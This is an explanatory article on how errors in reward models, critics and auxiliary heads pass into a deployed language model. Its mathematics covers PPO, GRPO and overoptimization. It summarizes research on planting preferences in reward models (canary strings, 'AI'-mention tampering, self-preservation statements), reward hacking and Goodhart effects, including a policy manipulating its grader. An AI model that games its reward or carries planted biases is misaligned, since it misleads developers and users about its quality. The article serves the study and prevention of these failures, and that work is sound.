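# Do Discarded Reward Models, Critics and Auxiliary Heads Affect the Safety of the Deployed Model?

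## Which networks are discarded after training, and what do they do before that?

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, something scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. For a long time, researchers used it mainly to train programs that play games or control robots. Developers now also use it to turn a language model that has only learned to continue text into an assistant that follows instructions or works through mathematics problems.

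The policy, sometimes called the actor, is the network that produces the outputs and the one that developers release. During training, a reward model scores its outputs, a critic predicts those scores, and auxiliary heads (extra output layers) make it learn side tasks that aren't needed afterward. Users never interact with these other networks, and developers mostly set them aside once training ends, but the effects of their mistakes may remain in the policy. For example, if a reward model scored confident-sounding answers too highly, the policy may keep sounding confident long after the reward model is discarded. A safety tester who has only the policy will see this tendency but not where it came from.

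### One training step on one prompt

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Most later work modifies this method. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human rankings of answers, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts using the Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) algorithm.

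Suppose one prompt is a word problem whose answer is 5. The policy writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model reads the prompt and the finished reply and returns a single number, the reward. The critic reads the same text and predicts the reward at each token. Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), illustrates this with a reply that earns 0.73, for which the critic's successive predictions are 0.45, 0.55, 0.62, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.73. Subtracting each prediction from the reward gives the advantage, an estimate of how much better the reply turned out than the critic predicted. Here the advantage starts at 0.28 and shrinks to zero at the last token, where the prediction equals the reward.

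Then the weights move. In its plain form the update is

change in weights ∝ advantage × gradient of log π(token | text so far)

where π is the probability that the policy gave to the token. A positive advantage makes the token more likely in that context and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO adds a limit: once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction since the policy wrote the reply, the algorithm stops pushing it further in that direction.

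The other two networks affect the policy in this step only by helping to set the multiplier on the gradient. If the critic had predicted 0.90 at the fourth token, the advantage there would have been −0.17, and training would have made a token from a good answer less likely. Whether such mistakes cancel over many samples depends on how the algorithm computes the advantage.

### What the networks learn

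A reward model is usually a language model with its final, word-choosing layer swapped for one that outputs a number. It learns from comparisons: a labeler sees several replies to the same prompt and ranks them. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which assumes that the chance of someone preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

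P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Here x is the prompt and r is the score. If the two replies score the same, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen reply scores 2 points higher, its chance is 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

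The loss depends only on the difference between two replies' scores, so a single score means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score would not change the loss. OpenAI had to shift its reward model's scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero. Whether a reply is true affects the loss only through the labelers' choices, and InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Most of the replies they compared came from earlier, supervised models rather than from the policies that the reward model later scored. The reward model could therefore already be quite inaccurate when reinforcement learning begins.

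Developers rarely let the policy chase the score without restraint. The usual objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is a reply that the policy wrote and π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that starting point, and β sets the price of moving. OpenAI included the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. The objective has an exact solution, which reweights the starting model's replies according to their scores. In training on problems with checkable answers, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers now switch the penalty off.

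The critic, or value model, has a different job. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, describe the typical version as a copy of the language model with a layer that outputs a single number. In the simplest setting it learns by squared error:

loss = sum over tokens of (V(text so far) − R)²

with V the prediction and R the reward that the finished reply earned. A reward model normally stays fixed while the policy trains, so that the target holds still. The critic cannot stay fixed, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains, because it estimates what the *current* policy will earn, and that changes with every update. The two networks can still be close relatives. OpenAI started InstructGPT's critic from the weights of its reward model, so at the outset the critic presumably shared the reward model's misjudgments.

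An auxiliary head makes an additional prediction from the policy network's internal features. Training adds the head's loss, times a coefficient, to the main loss, so errors in that prediction also change layers that the main task uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, built such modules into its V3 model to predict tokens further ahead than the next one. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that the modules are mainly meant to improve the main model's performance and that developers can discard them after training. Developers can also keep them for speculative decoding, in which a lightweight predictor drafts tokens and the full model checks them. The design has since spread to MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next, according to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026).

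A critic can also be an auxiliary head, when developers attach it to the policy instead of building it as a separate network. Its squared-error loss then changes weights that the policy uses to generate text.

| Network | What trains it | What passes from it to the policy | What usually happens to it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Human (or AI) preferences between replies | A score for each finished reply | Developers set it aside, or train a new one for the next round |
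| Critic | The rewards that the current policy earns | A prediction at each token, which goes into the advantage; also weight changes, if it shares layers with the policy | Developers set it aside |
| Reference model | Nothing during reinforcement learning; it is a frozen copy | A penalty for moving away from the starting point | Developers set it aside |
| Auxiliary head | A side task, such as predicting later tokens | Weight changes in the shared layers | Developers remove it, or keep it to speed up generation |
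| Prompted general model as grader | Its own developer's training, for general use | A score, often against a written list of criteria | It stays in use elsewhere |
| Specialist teacher | Its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Token probabilities that the final model learns to match | Developers set it aside once the final model has learned from it |

### Practice in 2026

Many training runs no longer have a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several replies to the same prompt and uses their average score in place of a critic's estimate. If two of eight replies are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct reply then gets an advantage (its score minus the average) of 0.75, and each wrong one gets −0.25. The standard version also divides these by the spread of the scores. Every token in a reply receives the same advantage,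 so the method does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within a reply, but it avoids errors from a critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the open-source community largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek used GRPO for its R1 reasoning model. The reasons given were memory, simplicity and the poor quality of critics' estimates.

Critics are regaining some popularity, mainly because agents work on longer tasks and each extra attempt takes more compute. In over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better than GRPO when each update used few attempts, and that GRPO tended to catch up as the number grew. On short mathematics problems, GRPO matched or beat PPO at 256 or 1,024 attempts per update, depending on how heavily PPO relied on its critic. On long tasks in a computer terminal,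 it matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest number tested. Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral AI and two Montreal institutions, improved their critic by giving it information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer, and it then beat the group average in every comparison they ran. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) argues for generative critics, which in its tests improved more with model size than the usual kind. Critics' errors therefore still matter, even though many current open models were trained without a critic.

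Not all critics are discarded. DeepMind's Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero used a value network to guide their search for moves. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), researchers froze the critic from a finished PPO run and continued training with its calibrated prediction as the only reward. One version came to outperform ordinary PPO but then lost the gain.

Graders have changed even more than critics. For mathematics and code, developers often use a rule-based checker that compares the final answer or runs a set of tests. Where no such check exists, a general model can score replies against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that prompt. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small run in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about seven yes-or-no criteria per prompt. Gemini was not discarded after the run. A grader with a rubric can still be wrong, and *Reward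 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the resulting score as a proxy for what the developer wants.

For tasks that are hard to check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the conventional reward model and has the policy grade replies itself. Reinforcement learning improves the policy's judging alongside its answering. An auditor would find no discarded reward model for these tasks, because the judge and the policy are the same network. It is hard to say how common this is among closed labs, because they do not publish their full training recipes.

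### What counts as a lasting mark

Every reward model changes the policy by design, so the safety question is about its errors. The cleanest way to isolate their effect is to compare two hypothetical training runs with the same starting weights, prompts, algorithm and random seeds, but with the auxiliary network's error removed from the second. A lasting mark is a difference between the two deployed policies that remains once the network is gone. Removing the error means replacing a reward model's scores with ones that reflect what the developers really want, replacing a critic's estimates with the true expected reward at each token, or giving an auxiliary head correct targets for the side task. If the suspected mistake is the side task itself, the comparison run has to leave the head out.

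By this standard, comparing PPO with GRPO does not measure the effect of a critic's errors on the model, because GRPO removes the whole critic and changes the algorithm too. Two reinforcement learning runs can also differ by chance, so a convincing test needs several runs of each kind, which takes a lot of compute. Wei and colleagues ran five seeds per setting on simple control tasks, three on mathematics and only one on terminal agents. For human preferences, nobody has an error-free score to compare against. Researchers can plant a known error and compare with a run that lacks it, or use a better grader in place of the true score, but both methods only approximate the definition.

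An error could reach the policy by five routes:

- The score. If a grader overrates some kind of reply, training makes that kind more common. GRPO is as exposed to this as PPO.
- The advantage. A critic that expects too much or too little at some point in a reply changes how strongly training reinforces what the policy did there, and sometimes in which direction.
- Shared weights. An auxiliary head, or a critic attached to the policy, alters internal features that the policy goes on using after the head is gone.
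- The data the policy collects. A policy learns from its own attempts. If an early error makes one kind of reply rare, later batches contain few examples of it, and even a corrected grader gets little chance to reward it. A game-playing agent can likewise stop visiting the part of the game where it would have found out that it was wrong.
- Reused outputs. Near the end of R1's main reinforcement learning run, DeepSeek sampled replies from the model, filtered them, and fine-tuned on a set of about 800,000 examples. For V4 it trained more than ten specialist models and had the final one learn to match their token probabilities. A mistake by one specialist's grader could in this way reach a model that the grader never scored.

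## How does a reward model's error reach the policy?

The score is the most direct of these routes. For an idealized training run, an exact formula describes how the score affects the policy. It follows from the usual objective, the expected score minus the KL penalty.

### The ideal policy

For one prompt, the objective is a sum over every possible reply y:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

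To find the policy that makes this as large as possible, define a new distribution that multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r(y)/β). Dividing by a constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. Putting that in place of r(y) in the objective leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

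The term β · log Z is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. At that point the reward model's scores are part of the policy's probabilities, so deleting the reward model would not change the policy.

Now suppose the reward model gives an undeserved bonus b to every reply that has some feature, such as a confident tone, and scores everything else correctly. Compare the result with a run that lacks the bonus. Each reply with the feature gains an extra factor of exp(b/β), and the other replies gain nothing. Z changes too, but it divides both groups equally and drops out of the ratio between them:

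odds of the feature, with the error = odds without the error × exp(b/β)

An error of b = 0.5 moves the predicted preference between two equally good replies from 50–50 to 62–38. If 1% of replies would have had the feature anyway, the odds start at 1 to 99. With β = 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(5), or about 148, and the feature ends up in about 60% of replies. With β = 0.5, the factor is only 2.7, and the feature ends up in about 2.7% of replies. The same flaw can therefore make the feature very common or leave it rare, depending on β, which is set independently of the reward model. Only the ratio b/β matters. Doubling both β and every score gives the same policy, so it is hard to judge the damage from the size of a reward model's error without knowing β.

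If developers switch off the penalty (β = 0), the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring replies. How close a real policy gets to this ideal depends mostly on when training stops.

Some errors do no harm in this setting. If the reward model overrates every reply to a prompt by the same amount, the excess multiplies each reply's weight and Z by the same factor, which cancels. GRPO removes such an offset exactly when it subtracts the group's average score, and PPO's critic can learn to predict it. This matters because the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain the offset. The errors that can do harm are those that favor one reply over another reply to the same prompt.

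### How much gets through in practice

In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) planted a known preference in a reward model and measured how much of it the trained policy picked up. They wanted outsiders to be able to detect when a company trains on its users' private documents, but the experiment also tests the formula.

In 1% of the training examples, the researchers put a marker in the document and added an instruction to the question to insert a certain odd string in the answer if the marker was present. They tried emoji, runs of punctuation and made-up signatures in capital letters. Simulated feedback then favored answers that had the string when the marker was present, changing the chance of approval by at most 10 percentage points. They trained a reward model on this feedback, then trained small policies against it with PPO or GRPO. For each of two datasets they produced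 100 policies, half from runs that included the documents and half from runs that left them out. The test documents had not appeared in either stage of training.

The reward model learned the preference well. It scored an answer containing the string higher when the document had the marker, by 0.48 points on one dataset and 0.53 on the other. In the policies, the marker raised the log-probability of the string by only about 0.08 and 0.12 nats, which makes the string roughly 8% and 13% more likely. Chen and colleagues divide the policy's shift by the reward model's and report that 17% to 23% of the signal reached the policy. They describe reinforcement learning as a lossy channel.

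That percentage is hard to interpret because it divides nats by reward points. The formula converts reward points to nats by dividing the bonus by β, the KL coefficient. The defaults were 0.04 for GRPO and 0.01 for PPO, so a bonus of 0.48 should eventually have raised the log-odds of the string by 12 nats under GRPO and 48 under PPO. The policies picked up less than 1% of that. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because the 0.48 compares one answer across two documents, and so across two prompts. Some of it may be an offset that the reward model gives to every answer about a marked document. Such an offset would cancel out in the log-odds, which compare answers to the same prompt. The planted error clearly reached the policies, though much more weakly than the formula predicts, and neither percentage can be assumed to hold for other training runs.

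Chen and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the KL penalty. The formula already includes that penalty, though, and with coefficients this small it would have allowed an enormous shift. Other explanations seem more likely:

- Training stopped early. The formula describes the point at which no further change would help, and these runs made a single pass through the data, with PPO-style limits on how far each update could push a token.
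- The policy rarely tried the behavior. If 1% of replies have a feature, only about 8% of groups of eight contain even one example, and in the other groups GRPO has nothing to reinforce. If one reply in 10,000 has it, fewer than one group in 1,000 does. Chen and colleagues worded their instruction forcefully for this reason, so that the untrained policy would sometimes produce the string.
- Few prompts called for it. At 0.5% of the data the effect was weaker, and at 0.1% it was close to zero.
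- The test questions left out the instruction, so they measured only the part of the habit that had become attached to the marker itself.

A random string of capital letters is close to a worst case for transmitting an error from the reward model to the policy. People usually worry about errors such as rewarding length, flattery or a confident tone. The starting policy already produces these often and on many kinds of prompt, so I would be surprised if as much of the error were lost in transmission.

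The choice between PPO and GRPO made no significant difference, as one would expect for an error in the score. However, the same planted error can evidently affect some runs much more than others. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the clean policies, the test caught 67% of the affected policies on one dataset and 60% on the other, and the rest were hard to tell from clean ones.

### How errors get into the reward model

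A small, consistent bias in the human labels is enough to produce an undeserved bonus. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the same formula to trace such a bonus from the labels to the policy. Its hypothesis is that people who rate replies under sustained stress, for example after long exposure to disturbing material, come to favor replies that offer immediate emotional validation. If 20% of the labels come from people in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47. A reward model that fits those labels exactly gives the validating reply an extra log(0.53/0.47), or 0.12 points. This bonus more than triples the odds of that reply when β = 0.1 and multiplies them by about 400 when β = 0.02.

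Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the labels are biased on average and a larger dataset only lets the reward model learn that bias more precisely. Checking that raters agree doesn't help either if they all work under the same conditions. The numbers are illustrative, however. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis and a plan for testing it but present no data, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderators rather than people who compare chatbot replies.

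Even perfect labels would not give a perfect reward model, because the network starts out as a language model that already has biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. When the question asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed.

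The same difference already existed in the original language models. To show this, Christian and colleagues ran the formula backwards. For any two models π₁ and π₂, there is a reward that would turn one into the other:

r(y) = β · log(π₂(y) / π₁(y)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the harmless offset described earlier. With Gemma as the starting point and Llama as the result, and a weighting that leaves out words neither model would use, "Freedom" ranked at the top and "Love" near the bottom. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models tested.

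They then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings and data. On a set of 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Switching to a different collection of comparisons made little difference, but the number of comparisons mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 to bring the two close together. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Two published reward models, trained by a method that preserves more of the original language model, still differed widely from each other after more than 630,000.

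These experiments measured scores, mostly for one-word answers, so it is unclear how much of the difference a policy would absorb. But the formula suggests a reason for concern. When developers build the policy and the reward model from the same base model, as they often do, the base model's leaning enters the formula twice, through π₀ and through r. The KL penalty doesn't protect against this, because it pulls the policy back toward π₀, which has the same leaning.

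### When a bias travels with quality

The policy can also cause errors in the reward model, because developers often collect preferences on the policy's own replies. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built an extreme case in *Alignment Tampering*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good reply that mentioned "AI" or a poor reply that did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human labelers, then ranked four replies to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers kept the best and worst reply to each prompt as a training pair.

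In 41% of the pairs, only the winning reply mentioned "AI", while in 0.12% only the losing reply did. When two replies had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so a preference for the word doesn't explain the imbalance. Human labelers produced much the same imbalance. Because a comparison records only which reply won and not the reason, the reward model learned to reward the word along with the quality. On new pairs with otherwise similar content, it gave replies that mentioned "AI" an average of 5.84 points, against 5.23 for the others.

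That is an undeserved bonus of about 0.6. Under the formula with β = 0.1, such a bonus alone would raise a feature from 19% of replies to 99%. In the experiment, the share of replies with the word rose from 19% to 100% under PPO. It also reached 100% under Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. These results differ greatly from the canary experiment, probably because this policy produced the feature often from the start, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce.

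Hahm and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As n went from 1 to 16, the share of replies with the word rose from 20% to 60%. In a version without the trigger phrase, where the bias went with quality on every prompt, the results were:

| Replies to choose from | Chosen replies that mention "AI" |
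|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% |
| 4 | 81.6% |
| 8 | 93.6% |
| 16 | 97.2% |

With two replies to choose from, even a reward model that always picked a reply containing the word when it could would reach only about 70%, so this one came close to the maximum. Best-of-n can make a given reply at most n times as likely, a limit that training doesn't have. With 16 replies, a feature that starts at 1% can't exceed about 15%, whereas the ideal trained policy in the earlier example reached 60%.

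Best-of-16 raised the share of biased replies from 11% to 33% even when they were only slightly better than the others, but it did not raise the share when they were no better. The method also worked for more worrying content, including sexist claims, brand promotion and statements about self-preservation.

Not all of this growth came from the reward model's error. The researchers repeated the best-of-n test with four outside reward models, none of which favored the word in matched pairs, and its share still rose. The replies with "AI" were better, so accurate reward models picked them too. To isolate the effect of the error, the researchers trained new reward models on the tampered preferences and used them on ordinary policies whose quality did not depend on the word. PPO then raised the share from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in another. These results better estimate the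 effect of a biased reward model by itself, which is far below 100% but not negligible.

Fixing the problem was difficult. Two reward-modeling methods designed to resist reward hacking (getting a high score by means the designers did not intend) held the word to 59% and 67% of replies under PPO, but the policies also improved much less. With a third, the word reached 100% of replies. Collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model slowed the bias by the fifth round, because most of the compared replies then contained the word and the labels no longer favored it, but quality also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues deliberately engineered the starting policy, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a strong link.

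### Which pressure made a trait more common?

A deployed model may have an unwanted trait because the reward model overrated it or because the trait came along with something good. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for investigating such causes. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test explanations that have so far been mostly verbal. The aim is to find the pressure behind a misaligned trait and intervene there. Apollo, a safety organization, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

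A separate paper from a month earlier shows how one calculation of this kind can work. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each reply a trait score s, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. They let ω be the reply's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when replies that have the trait tend to be the ones that gain probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. It holds exactly for any update, as long as the trait is a property of the text itself. A trait measured inside the network needs an extra term, because the way the network represents it can change.

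The ideal policy obeys the same law. If a share p of its replies have a feature, and β falls gradually, the share changes at the rate

dp / d(1/β) = p(1 − p) × (average score with the feature − average score without it)

The difference in average scores comes partly from real quality and partly from the reward model's error. In the test with outside reward models, the part from real quality was large enough to spread the bias without the error. Growth starts slowly because of the factor p(1 − p), which is about 25 times as large when half the replies have the feature as when 1% do. An error that looks harmless early in training can therefore spread the feature to most replies later.

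Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a very small Qwen model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and a rule rewarded only correct answers. The share of suggestions that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. They measured how often a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer. In runs where at least half the suggestions were right, the model ended up following almost every wrong one. In those runs, the covariance summed over the updates closely matched the measured change.

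The grader made no mistakes in this experiment. The suggestions were right half the time, which beats guessing among four options, so the model earned reward by following them and kept following them even when they were wrong. This trait came from the training prompts, so a better grader would not have removed it. Measuring the covariance requires only replies and their probabilities under successive versions of the policy. Splitting it into deserved and undeserved parts also requires the reward model's scores for those replies and a better judgment of their quality. A lab that has kept neither the scores nor the reward model can no longer separate the two parts.

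## What happens when a policy is optimized too far against a reward model?

The Price equation describes the change in one trait at a time. To see the combined effect of all of a reward model's errors, researchers track the average quality of the policy's replies as optimization moves the policy further from its starting point. Quality usually rises at first, then falls once the policy is overoptimized.

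### Measuring the decline

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the first systematic measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labelers would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold reward, as the ground truth. They used this model to generate 100,000 comparisons between replies, set aside 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, with either PPO or best-of-n, and measured how the gold reward changed.

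One of the prompts was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given ten replies to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). Given 100, it picked a reply about a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). Given 30,000, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge, so the gold model makes mistakes too. Scores on single prompts are this erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

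Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, and R the gain in gold reward. The curves that fit were:

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · log d)

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

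To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative, α − β · log d − β, to zero. This gives

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is β · d

The gain returns to zero when log d = α/β, where d is e times its value at the peak. Since the KL divergence is d squared, the KL divergence at this point is always about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance.

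For illustrative, not fitted, values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain from reinforcement learning peaks at 1.36 when d = e, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. It returns to zero when d = e², a KL divergence of about 55 nats. With the same coefficients, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 nat (about 6 replies) and returns to zero at 4 nats (about 147 replies).

The fitted coefficients differ between the two methods, so these numbers can't be used to compare them. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a KL budget that works for one method can't be carried over to the other. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores.

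### What moves the peak

Larger reward models can be optimized further. In the reinforcement learning runs, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell steadily. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a modest drop in β has a large effect. In the illustrative example, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 nats to 20 and raises the gain at that point from 1.36 to 1.79.

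More comparisons helped too, but reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training on 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and overoptimization was similar in both. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

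Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty, which developers use to limit overoptimization, raised the proxy score a policy reached at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty acted like early stopping, in that it determined how far training went along the curve of gold score against KL divergence without changing the curve. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

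### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. Gao and colleagues discuss four versions of the law from a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z. High-scoring replies will then include some that are good and some that were merely lucky. If X and Z are normally distributed, the expected gold reward of a reply with score s is

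E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If quality and noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and a reply that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better on average. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the same reply is 1 point better on average. The fraction is never negative, so a higher score still means a better reply on average. This kind of noise therefore slows the rise in gold reward but can't make it fall.

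Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization pushes the policy beyond the replies that the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes much longer answers than any in that data, and the extra length no longer helps.

In causal Goodhart, a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it, as with the word "AI" in the tampering experiment. Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when a policy actively manipulates its grader, which these models were too weak to do.

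Noise can do more damage when it is occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, which become rarer with size more slowly than any exponential. Suppose errors larger than t points have a probability of 1/t³. A policy that finds an error of 10,000 points and exploits it in one reply out of 1,000 raises its average score by 10 points, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.02 nats. If it exploits an error of a million points in one reply out of 100,000, it gains the same 10 points with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. The score can therefore rise without limit while the policy stays almost identical to the starting model and is no better than it. A KL penalty doesn't rule this out. If the probability were e^−t instead, gaining 10 points this way would require a divergence of about 10 nats, however large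 the error.

Real reward models seem to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones and found scores that mostly looked normally distributed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. The best they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have required over 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the usual reason for the decline. Kwa and colleagues also proved that light-tailed errors do no lasting harm if they are independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. A grader with a bounded score, such as a checker that returns 0 or 1, avoids the heavy-tail problem, though it can still be wrong.

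### Why an accurate reward model can still produce a bad policy

Making the reward model very accurate may not prevent these problems, because tests average its error over replies like those in its training data, and optimization changes which replies the policy produces.

Lukas Fluri and colleagues, in a summary of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2025, give the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Suppose such answers make up one in 10,000 training replies. A reward model that wrongly gives them the top score, and scores everything else perfectly, has an average error of at most 0.01% of the range of possible scores. But a policy that maximizes this model's score will answer harmful requests only in this way.

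Error-regret mismatch occurs when a reward model has low average error but a policy optimized against it has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible policy. If the training data cover every possible reply, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. However, the permitted error shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest reply, and a language model has so many possible replies that no realistic amount of training would make the error small enough. A KL penalty doesn't restore the guarantee when some bad replies are rare enough under the starting policy, because the reward model can overrate them by enough to outweigh the penalty.

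This worst-case result proves that such a reward model could exist, but does not establish how often training produces one. A real policy would also have to happen to produce the rare reply before training could reinforce it.

Milder mismatches occur in practice. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge which of two stories was better. Some judges answered directly and others reasoned first. The gold standard was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often on human-written stories, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak score in seven of eight matched settings. Training a judge for longer could also make it more accurate but lead to a worse policy. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2%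 accuracy than it did later in training, at 82.3%.

It remains unclear which kind of judge trains policies to write better stories. The gold judge also answers directly, so it may have favored policies trained by judges that do the same. A different judge preferred those policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set still poorly predicted how well it trained a policy, although both measurements came from the same gold judge.

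### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In a simplified model where gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they proved that the gain can't exceed roughly

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(pM)})

K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is below log(pM), the ceiling rises with √K, the distance d in the earlier formulas. Beyond that point, the amount of data limits the ceiling, and more optimization can't raise it. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the useful KL budget by only about 2.3 nats. If p were 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by 22%.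 Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for scaling up a budget that already works than for choosing one from scratch.

The tests of the law used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M explained only 57%. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the square-root curve when the labels were noisy. The data clearly show slow growth but don't firmly establish the square root. These tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples without training any policy, so the budget in nats may be quite different for reinforcement learning.

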